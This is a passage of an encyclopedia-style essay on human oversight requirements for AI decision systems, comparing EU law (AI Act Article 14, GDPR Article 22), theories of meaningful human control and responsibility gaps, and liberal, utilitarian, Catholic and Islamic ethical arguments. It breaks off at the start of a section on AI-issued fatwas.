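# Human oversight requirements for AI systems across ethical and cultural traditions

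## What human oversight of AI means and what it has to settle

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system in use and can correct, override or stop it. Many laws and international texts now require some form of it, for instance for systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a visa. Since the early 2010s, diplomats have also debated it for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Defenders of the requirement usually appeal to a person's right to govern their own life, every person's moral status, or the need for someone to be accountable for what happens. Ethical traditions understand these ideas differently. A liberal philosopher, a Confucian and a Catholic theologian may agree that a human should oversee an AI system but disagree about who that should be and on whose behalf they should act.

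Human oversight requires more than a person's presence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses an example from the weapons debate of an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The machine may depend on that button, but the operator has neither the information nor the options to change anything that matters. Other operators have ample information and options but misjudge what the machine can do or cannot react properly under pressure.

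### In the loop, on the loop, and in advance

Engineers and lawyers use the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. "In the loop" can describe a worker who labels training examples, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop when the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop when the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them from outside.

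The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss on the scales engineers use to grade automation, where the two can be one level apart. At level five of one well-known scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the official in charge is at lunch, the computer will therefore act at level six but not at level five.

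One machine can combine several set-ups. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, it brakes faster than any driver could react, so the driver has no live control over the braking but may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

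In anticipatory oversight, people set a system's goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must refer a matter to a person before it acts. Baum and Laux count this as a way of being on the loop, alongside live monitoring and periodic review of logs. Periodic review can improve only future decisions, unless the reviewer sees decisions before they take effect, whereas anticipatory oversight shapes what the system may do in the first place. It differs from ordinary design because the overseer works on a system in use, for a particular setting, and can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make this form of oversight indispensable, because an agent takes too many small steps for anyone to approve each one.

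None of these positions alone makes a person an overseer. Baum and Laux also require that the person be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and, if necessary, intervene to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. A supervisor who watches attentively may be overseeing well even if they let every output pass, because they would have challenged a faulty one.

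It also matters whether the overseer's judgment is independent of the system. Baum and Laux compare an operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and forms her own view of the traffic with a clinician who has long worked beside an AI warning system in intensive care. The clinician has gradually come to judge which patients are in danger the way the system does, and she still reasons that way when she overrides an alert. She has full power to correct the system, but her judgment is a weaker check on it.

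### Two European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed statement of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit, policing and border control as well as safety components of products. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, as appropriate and proportionate:

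- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

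These duties mostly concern design. A provider can build the stop button and explain the output, but cannot ensure that someone presses the button at the right moment. The item on automation bias is also modest, since people can be aware of a bias and still act on it.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

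Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, as overseer, is always on the loop, because a person whose act the process needs is a component of it. The two-person check is a problem for this claim. The law requires two officers to confirm before anyone may act, so the process needs their confirmation, yet the legislator put them under the heading "Human oversight". Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can be both an overseer and a component. Still, it seems better to keep their causal distinction and drop the claim that oversight happens only from outside the process, since the officers oversee because they check separately and may refuse.

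Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Under the original timetable, every rule of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the national bodies that will assess compliance. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use a hiring system marketed in early 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it, provided its design does not change significantly.

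An older European rule gives rights to the affected person, meaning the person about whom, or for whom, someone uses the system's output. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. These exceptions require safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

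The scope of Article 22 depends on the word "solely". Read literally, it excludes any decision with a person somewhere in the chain, even one who approves whatever the machine proposes. Baum and Laux conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere human presence that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. Courts and legislators have narrowed the loophole somewhat. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so the later involvement of a bank employee does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22. The United Kingdom's replacement text, *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The EU's wording could also change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance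 on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position for talks on amending the GDPR.

However, Baum and Laux's comparison omits an advantage of Article 22, which is that it gives the affected person a right. Article 14 gives powers to the overseer and no role to the affected person.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of what makes a person's involvement meaningful on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way people decide and derive two necessary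 conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if things were different. A weapon system, for example, would have to register children at the target if they were there, register their absence if they were not, and change its behaviour accordingly if the commander's moral reasons changed. A system can produce good results and still fail this test. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

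The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design, program, operate or deploy the system be able to understand its capabilities, its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for a machine's act can likewise be traced to a commander who chose to deploy it or an engineer who misunderstood it.

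Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition requires only that a system track human reasons, and leaves open whose. The reasons might be those of the operator, the designer or the legislator, and the condition does not guarantee that the reasons of the person affected will count. A system can also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and it does what she wants, she is in control and culpable. Deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral view, so people who accept both conditions can still disagree about whether a given system meets them.

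Baum and colleagues try to fill this gap by appealing to roles. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent should track the reasons she has as a supervisor of students, a colleague, and a member of an institution with confidentiality rules, rather than whatever happens to motivate her at the time. This settles that the reasons that count in such a case are those of the person who delegates. But people can still disagree about what each role requires, since societies differ over what a parent, a doctor or an official owes to others. Baum and colleagues concede that reasonable people in comparable positions may set different limits for their agents.

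### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If a machine keeps learning after release, its makers can no longer predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

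Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias had found only one of several problems, a gap in culpability. They give the example of a car crash involving a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, a standards agency, a licensing body and data from many other drivers, where each party has a legitimate excuse. AI can also leave people without explanations. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, or a public agency may rely on a private company's system that citizens cannot scrutinise. Another gap, in what they call active responsibility, arises when engineers or managers do not see preventing harm as their job. Large bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that philosophers who consider the whole problem a false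 one underestimate how far AI changes the conditions for blame.

Whether appointing an overseer closes the gap depends on what control the overseer has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The gap remains even though every post is filled, because no single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Blaming the commanders anyway could be unfair, and courts could find it hard.

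### Four questions for any oversight rule

Any rule on human oversight has to settle who oversees, what triggers a review, what power the overseer has, and who the overseer answers to. The two European articles cover all four unevenly.

Article 14 requires the overseers to be "natural persons", which rules out using a second machine. It does not specify whether the overseer should be an employee of the deployer or an outsider, or whether they should be a specialist or someone who shares the affected person's way of life. It also does not provide for a community or council to hold the power of oversight collectively.

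Under Article 14, review usually begins when the overseer notices that something is wrong. Under the safeguards that go with Article 22, it can begin when the affected person asks for it. This matters because a rejected applicant may know at once that the system has confused her with somebody else, while the overseer sees an ordinary rejection. In anticipatory oversight, a condition set in advance, such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar kind of case, triggers the review.

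An overseer's power can range from giving advice to reversing a decision or shutting the system down. Article 14 grants strong powers on paper, but an overseer who is allowed to press "stop" and loses a bonus for every delay has much less power in practice.

Article 14 does not specify whom the overseer must answer to. Candidates include the employer, a regulator, a court, a profession, the affected person, a community and, for many believers, God. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer to others for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions.

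### Autonomy, personhood, agency and tradition

The terms autonomy, personhood and agency are easy to confuse in arguments about these questions. Autonomy is a person's capacity or right to govern their own life. When engineers call a machine "autonomous", they mean only that it acts without human input. Philosophers of relational autonomy hold that people become and remain able to govern themselves through relationships and social conditions, so a patient who decides with her family may be exercising her autonomy rather than giving it up. Personhood is the status of being a person. Some traditions hold that human beings have it from the start, others that they acquire it, or acquire it more fully, through relationships and conduct. Agency is the ability to act, and a moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A newborn is not a moral agent but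 has moral standing, meaning that its interests count in their own right. A defender of oversight may therefore be trying to protect the affected person's autonomy, insist on that person's status, or find an agent to hold responsible, and an arrangement that achieves one of these aims can fail at the others.

A tradition is a continuing body of thought and practice whose members argue with one another, often for centuries, and it is also distinct from a country. Confucian thinkers have lived in China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam, and disagreed within each. Catholics in Poland, Brazil and the Philippines share a church but live under very different laws. India is home to Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and people of no religion. A Chinese regulation may owe more to industrial policy or the ruling party's interests than to Confucius, and a survey of Japanese adults does not measure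 Shinto. Evidence about a population or a statute bears on a tradition only if someone can show the connection, for example through respondents' beliefs or the drafters' stated reasons.

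## The liberal case from individual autonomy and dignity

Liberal political philosophers regard people as free and equal, and hold that anyone who exercises power over them must be able to justify it. On this view, if an AI system denies a woman a welfare benefit and nobody will explain the decision or listen to her objections, she may have a complaint even if the system is usually right. The argument owes most to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, although later writers had to add several steps to derive a right to a hearing from his work.

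### Kant on persons and things

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes things, which have a price, from persons, who have dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but a person has no equivalent, because a person is capable of morality. Kant concludes that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" allows us to use people as means, as we do when we hire a plumber, provided we also treat them as ends.

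Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The lender cannot share his purpose, since his plan works only while she is unaware of it. He would wrong her even if she never missed the money, because the plan makes it impossible for her to agree to it.

The contemporary philosopher Rainer Forst concludes that we owe people reasons. *The Grounds of Critique* (Forst, 2011) argues that having dignity means that others may not subject a person to rules or institutions they cannot properly justify to her. Applied to oversight, this means that a decision about someone's liberty or livelihood respects her only if it rests on grounds she could accept. She has to know those grounds to judge them, and the decision maker may get them wrong without hearing what she knows about her own case. Deciding her case through a process that can neither provide reasons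 nor take account of hers therefore treats her as a thing.

This does not mean she must get what she wants. Kant points out that a criminal cannot escape punishment by asking how the judge would like to be punished. For Kant, an autonomous will obeys only laws that it could give to itself and to everyone else, which is different from being free to live as one prefers. His texts support a claim to be given a justification more directly than a claim to choose.

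### From a French statute to a European right

French legislators wrote a related claim into the data protection act of January 1978. The act's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), begins by requiring that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, rights or liberties. Article 2 bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing a person's conduct on automated processing that defines that person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions may use such processing, but not as their only basis. Article 3 lets people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

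The rule for courts requires more than oversight, because a judge who carefully reviewed a personality profile and then based her ruling on it would still break the law. When France revised the act four decades later, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated the ban for courts, and a parliamentary committee adopted the amendment.

The weaker rule, against decisions that rest only on automated processing, is the one that spread. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to enact a version of it, and the GDPR made it directly enforceable from 2018. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago and the best-known critic of the right, found in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the earlier laws had had little practical effect and that there was little record of why the drafters of the 1995 rule wanted it. His history makes it hard to claim that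 the rule comes from Kant, even if it fits his ideas well. Kant's influence is easier to see in a 2006 ruling that Huq also discusses, in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked planes because the state would be treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

American courts have taken a few steps in the same direction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Support for the general idea now extends well beyond liberal states. *The right to human decision* lists China and the United Arab Emirates among the idea's endorsers, along with the African Union, Canada, the EU, the United States and Uruguay.

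### Consent, a hearing and an answerable official

People who defend the right often appeal to autonomy, dignity and democracy together, but the three call for different arrangements.

If the aim is to protect the affected person's autonomy, the obvious remedy is to let her choose, through advance consent or a right to opt out. She should then be free to choose the machine, perhaps because she would rather not discuss her debts with a bank clerk. But consent does little to protect her autonomy if she has no realistic way to refuse, and Huq notes that companies might collect it routinely. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) rejects deals in which people must give up privacy to obtain basic services, and calls for a person in the loop for every consequential decision.

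The argument from dignity starts from a different complaint, that nobody tried to understand the person's situation, and its remedy is a hearing. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron lists what governments must provide before they impose a penalty, stigma or serious loss. The list includes an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and argue about the law, reasons "responsive to the evidence and arguments presented", and some right of appeal.

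Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into the result. A consent form would not have helped her, since she could have agreed to the check without knowing it would go wrong.

Democratic accountability concerns everyone who lives under a rule. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, *An Answer to the Question*, Kant tests a law by asking whether a people could impose it on itself. Forst describes a right to take an active part in justifying the basic arrangements of one's society. This argument supports having an official who answers to courts, legislators or voters for the choice of system, including what it predicts and which errors it tolerates. That official need not meet individuals such as Catherine Taylor.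 The argument applies less strongly to private lenders, because citizens can hold them accountable only through regulation.

A plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada would meet some of these demands better than others. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The stated aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would get a hearing, and an official would be answerable for the result. But a referee can hardly weigh a transcript in five minutes. The agency would also investigate every discrepancy between referee and tool, which could discourage referees from disagreeing with it.

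### Whether a stranger's review makes anyone freer

The appeal to autonomy has a serious weakness, because human review can leave a person with no more control over her own life. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant a loan, and an employee then reviews her file and refuses her again. A stranger has now judged her by standards she did not choose. Even if he had approved the loan, she would have depended on his discretion.

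Kant's essay on enlightenment makes the difficulty worse. Kant mocks people who let a book understand for them, a spiritual adviser have a conscience for them and a doctor choose their diet. These guardians are all human or made by humans, so the essay gives no reason to prefer a human guardian to a mechanical one. Kant also accepts that officials at their posts must obey rather than argue, and calls such an official "part of the machine". Officials who may not depart from the rules cannot act on a good reason, even if they listen to it politely.

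Review adds to the affected person's autonomy if she controls part of it. She may be able to start it, correct the facts, learn what to change before she applies again, or choose who speaks for her. Huq questions whether participation has value for its own sake, citing the American right to counsel, which usually protects a defendant's choice of lawyer rather than any wish to take part personally. The example also suggests that an advocate chosen by the applicant could do more for her autonomy than a reviewer chosen by the bank.

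### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq doubts that any of these interests requires a human decision. He writes about governments that use predictive systems to hand out benefits or apply coercion, as in welfare, bail and sentencing. People already choose the data, the design and the outcome to predict, so a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgement after the system has classified someone.

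Huq does not accept that treatment by a person is always more respectful than treatment by a machine. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in minutes and may simply dislike her. He mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. An impersonal process could be more dignified for people whom society already stigmatises.

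Huq argues that designers supply the reasons for a system's decisions in advance, when they choose what it should predict and from what data. Governments also make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

Huq's most interesting argument concerns appeals. Catherine Taylor's case is persuasive partly because we know that she was right. A real reviewer would also hear from people the system had correctly turned down, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, and could not reliably tell them from people like Catherine. Wealth and education would probably influence who appealed. An undeserving claimant who won might take a benefit from someone needier, and a dangerous defendant who won might commit a violent crime. Huq also cites evidence that officials who override risk scores often make the predictions worse. He concludes that the state should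 repair a flawed system for everyone rather than add a reviewer for those who complain.

Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail to later work. He considers many of the systems that governments were using in 2020 highly flawed, so he is not defending them.

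Huq excludes decisions for which there is no good measure of the outcome, such as a teacher's quality, and decisions that involve moral judgement. The second exclusion may cover more than he suggests. Officials who decide whether a worker had good cause to quit, or whether a parent neglected a child, make a moral judgement as well as a factual one, and such questions are common in welfare work.

### What it takes to contest a decision

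Huq asks whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and says that an error in her case does not by itself establish a wrong. He compares this with criminal trials, where the reasonable doubt standard implies that we tolerate some mistaken convictions. But we also let convicted people appeal, and an innocent prisoner still has a claim even if the courts rarely make mistakes. Huq concedes in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their participation as equals. He says only that he does not find the view compelling.

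Huq's account of reasons also has a weakness. Waldron requires reasons that respond to what a claimant has just said, and reasons that designers settled years ago cannot do so. Huq answers that many legal rules admit only a fixed list of facts, so new information often makes no difference. In Taylor's case, however, the objection was that the check had flagged her by mistake, and such a mistake matters under any rule.

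Scholars who work on contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision, go further. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats a right to contest as obliging organisations to give people a way to challenge automated decisions and get an adequate response. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that technical explanations of a model's output are not enough for people to mount a challenge. If decision makers cannot properly support a challenge, it may be questionable whether they should automate the decision at all. On this view, even the right in Article 86 of the AI Act is only a start. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes that right as covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

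These replies do not strictly require a human. Huq was writing about systems that turn fixed data into a score or a category. A language model can now take a written objection and produce a relevant reply, which weakens the premise that machines can neither receive reasons nor give them. The liberal can still say that a reply justifies a decision only if someone takes responsibility for it and can admit a mistake and bear the consequences. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments from the failings of human judges leave out. These points give a stronger reason to have a person with real power at the appeal than to have one at every first decision.

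### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers have revised the liberal idea of autonomy. They kept the ideal of self-government, which men had often denied to women, but rejected the idea that individuals achieve it alone. Because self-government depends on upbringing, education and the respect of others, oppression can damage it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected much of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Mackenzie's later essay *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014) distinguishes between having the freedom and opportunity to direct one's life, having the skills to act on one's own values, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so.

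A claimant may have a right of appeal and never use it, because years of refusals have taught her that her word does not count. An overseer who looks only at consent forms and appeals will miss this problem, which Mackenzie's account explains. Her account also partly answers the objection about strangers, since a reviewer who takes the claimant seriously can strengthen her sense that she may speak for herself. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky had made a similar point in *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989), arguing that welfare hearings can make recipients participants in a decision instead of its passive objects. A humiliating hearing would do the reverse, and a relational theorist should accept that part of Huq's argument.

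*Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) applies a similar idea to machine learning. It argues that because autonomy depends on a supportive society, protecting it also means protecting privacy, justice and transparency. On this view, oversight must cover the conditions in which people form their choices. If a job site shows women fewer well-paid vacancies, for example, each woman still applies freely for the jobs she sees, and there may be no rejected application for anyone to review. An overseer would find the problem only by examining what the site shows to different groups. Claimants may also need time, advice and an advocate to make use of a right to contest decisions.

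This revision risks paternalism, and relational theorists disagree about how far to take it. Some ask only whether a person reflected adequately on her preferences, whatever those preferences are. Stoljar argues that preferences shaped by oppressive norms can fail to be autonomous even after adequate reflection. An overseer who took her view as permission to overrule people could become one of Kant's guardians. It is safer for overseers to widen people's options and remove pressure, and to leave the choice with the person. Some African philosophers also call autonomy relational, but often as part of a different account of what a person is.

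### The utilitarian view

Utilitarians judge acts and rules by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, so they support human oversight only where it does more good than the alternatives. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct half of those errors but wrongly reverse 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors. Review therefore raises the total from 50 errors to 63, and it also adds salaries and delays.

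Counting errors is not enough, because some do more harm than others. If the reviewers free 25 people who should never have been jailed and their own mistakes are small overpayments, the review may be well worth having. Its effects on people's attitudes also matter. Huq cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others linking fair treatment by officials to greater willingness to obey the law, though he notes that other scholars have challenged it. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill valued individual choice partly because people develop their judgement by using it, which gives a utilitarian some reason to care about consent.

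A utilitarian may also favour a firm legal right of appeal, reasoning that officials allowed to drop appeals that seemed wasteful would drop too many. But that support would still depend on the right's results. If hearings slightly increased errors overall, a Kantian could accept this so that each person could answer the case against her, while a utilitarian could accept it only if being heard benefited people more than the extra errors harmed them.

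## Catholic, Islamic and Jewish cases from moral accountability before God

Under liberal arguments for oversight, somebody must be able to answer to the claimant, a court or the voters. Many Catholics, Muslims and Jews believe that this person will also answer to God. In outline, they argue that moral judgement belongs to beings with a conscience, that God holds those beings to account for how they judge, and that they cannot hand this duty to something God will not judge. On this view, a bank manager may let a machine sort loan applications, but she remains accountable to God for the applicants it turns away.

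### Conscience and mercy in Catholic teaching

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a papal letter of high authority, to AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that he signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. The Vatican released the new letter ten days later.

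In paragraph 99, Leo holds that AI has no conscience and bears no responsibility. This was already Catholic teaching under his predecessor, Pope Francis. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican doctrinal note on AI, holds that only humans are moral agents, because only they decide freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Francis's distinction between machines, which make technical choices by fixed criteria or statistics, and human beings, who "in their hearts are capable of deciding". A machine may pick the option a good person would, but it does not recognise that option as good or feel bound by it.

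The Vatican also insists that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and mentions unborn children and unconscious patients. The Catholic case therefore does not base human authority over machines on superior intelligence, so that authority does not lapse where machines do better. An unconscious patient's dignity explains why others must treat her well, but the Catholic case also needs its appeal to conscience to explain why a human should make the decisions about her.

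Catholics also understand autonomy differently from most liberals. *Antiqua et nova* describes it as a gift from God, to be used in serving others, and holds that having more of it makes a person more responsible. Consent therefore relieves others of less responsibility than it does in the liberal view. For example, a lender still owes care to an applicant who has agreed to an automated decision.

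In paragraphs 102 to 105, Leo discusses institutions that delegate decisions about jobs, credit and services, and he raises mercy as well as accountability. Mercy in the stricter sense is hard to automate because it requires someone who could insist on a claim to give it up for the sake of a particular person. A bank can program leniency, for example by giving three extra months to any borrower who has lost a job, but that is a rule, and every borrower who meets its terms can claim the extension.

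The objection is that mercy can be arbitrary. An official may forgive the debts of people who remind her of her sister, at taxpayers' expense. Huq's worry about powerful strangers applies fully here. Thomas Aquinas held that mercy completes justice and does not destroy it, but this doesn't tell a welfare office which of two debtors to forgive. To allow for mercy, an office would probably have to record each exception and the reason for it, so that others in the same position could ask for the same treatment.

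The Vatican wants human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility, and someone to be accountable at each stage. People who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for "the power they have delegated". The Vatican acknowledges in its note that learning systems make it difficult to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong, a problem Matthias called the responsibility gap. Catholic moral theology cannot close this gap by declaring the user guilty, because grave sin requires knowledge and consent. It seems better to read the teaching as requiring users to find out what a system does to people before they run it, and not to hand it the decision if they can't find out.

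### Subsidiarity

Leo's most distinctive contribution to the debate on oversight is to tie it to participation and subsidiarity (paragraphs 107 to 109). Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions stay with the smallest community competent to make them, while larger bodies help where smaller ones cannot manage. Pius XI gave the principle its classic formulation in 1931. *Antiqua et nova* had mentioned it in a single sentence about managing AI responsibly at every level of society.

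Suppose a town uses an AI system to assign children to schools. If Article 14 of the EU AI Act applied, a trained employee with the power to override the system would satisfy it. Under subsidiarity, parents and teachers would also have a say in the system's goals, such as short journeys or keeping siblings together, and a way to have the system changed.

The word "competent" limits how much oversight can stay local. A parents' council cannot inspect a model trained by a company on another continent, and the Vatican observes that no one person can completely oversee the datasets involved. The sensible division is for the town to judge the system's goals and effects and for a national regulator to test the model. Families disliked by the local majority would also need a way to appeal to someone outside the town.

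Participation also makes it harder to hold any one person accountable. If forty parents vote for a rule that leaves one child with a two-hour journey, it isn't obvious who is responsible for the result. The town would still have to name someone to carry out the council's wishes, with the power to refuse unjust ones.

### Trust and liability in Islam

The Qur'an describes human beings as God's stewards on earth, a role called *khilafa*, and tells how humanity accepted a trust (*amana*) that the heavens, the earth and the mountains had declined. A steward manages someone else's property, so he may not use it just as he likes. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) apply this to the technology industry in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*. They cite the Prophet Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd responsible for a flock, and conclude that executives who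 build AI systems for billions of people hold a trust that goes well beyond avoiding lawsuits.

Islamic law has a more exact term, *taklif*, for the status that machines lack. It means accountability under God's law, and a person who has it, normally an adult of sound mind, is called a *mukallaf*. Small children do not have it but can still cause damage, so jurists have long dealt with damage by beings they could not blame. An essay in The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) adds that AI has no *niyyah*, the intention on which the religious value of an act depends.

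AbuTaleb and colleagues base their liability rules on the classical law of damages. A direct causer must pay for harm even if the act was otherwise permissible. An indirect causer must pay only if the act was impermissible and its link to the harm is firmly established. Where both are involved, the direct causer usually pays. An AI system can be neither, since both categories cover only accountable humans. Liability therefore falls on the programmer, the deployer or the user, depending on how the harm came about. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject comparing an AI system to a child or a trained dog, because designers can constrain a system with safeguards, certainty thresholds and human approvals.

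Classical jurists also separated liability from sin, so someone may owe compensation without having sinned, or sin without owing anything. This partly closes the responsibility gap, since a victim can receive payment even when nobody deserves blame. A gap remains if the developer took every reasonable precaution, the user acted properly, and the system still did harm that neither could foresee, because there may then be no direct human causer and no impermissible indirect act. AbuTaleb and colleagues reply that harms generally come from companies that release immature systems for speed or profit. That is often true, but their reply works only if it is also true in cases like this one.

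The aims of Islamic law (*maqasid*) guide what overseers should protect. Classical scholars listed these aims as preserving religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. AbuTaleb and colleagues derive design rules from them. For example, preserving the intellect might require AI to support people's moral reasoning rather than replace it, which might in turn require a chatbot to refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. Where there are both benefits and harms, jurists weigh them and normally put preventing harm first, but this weighing cannot justify what the law clearly forbids.

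In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub (2023) argues for a pluralist approach to ethical standards for AI, on the ground that the debate has been mostly Western. Governments have made a similar complaint. According to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 member countries of ICESCO, an Islamic counterpart to UNESCO, approved the charter in March 2025.

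### May a machine issue a fatwa?

A fatwa is an opinion on a question of Islamic law, given by a qualified scholar called a mufti. UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* explains that a fatwa guides people without binding them legally. Jan (2026) reports in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* that Muslims increasingly put questions of Islamic law to chatbots.

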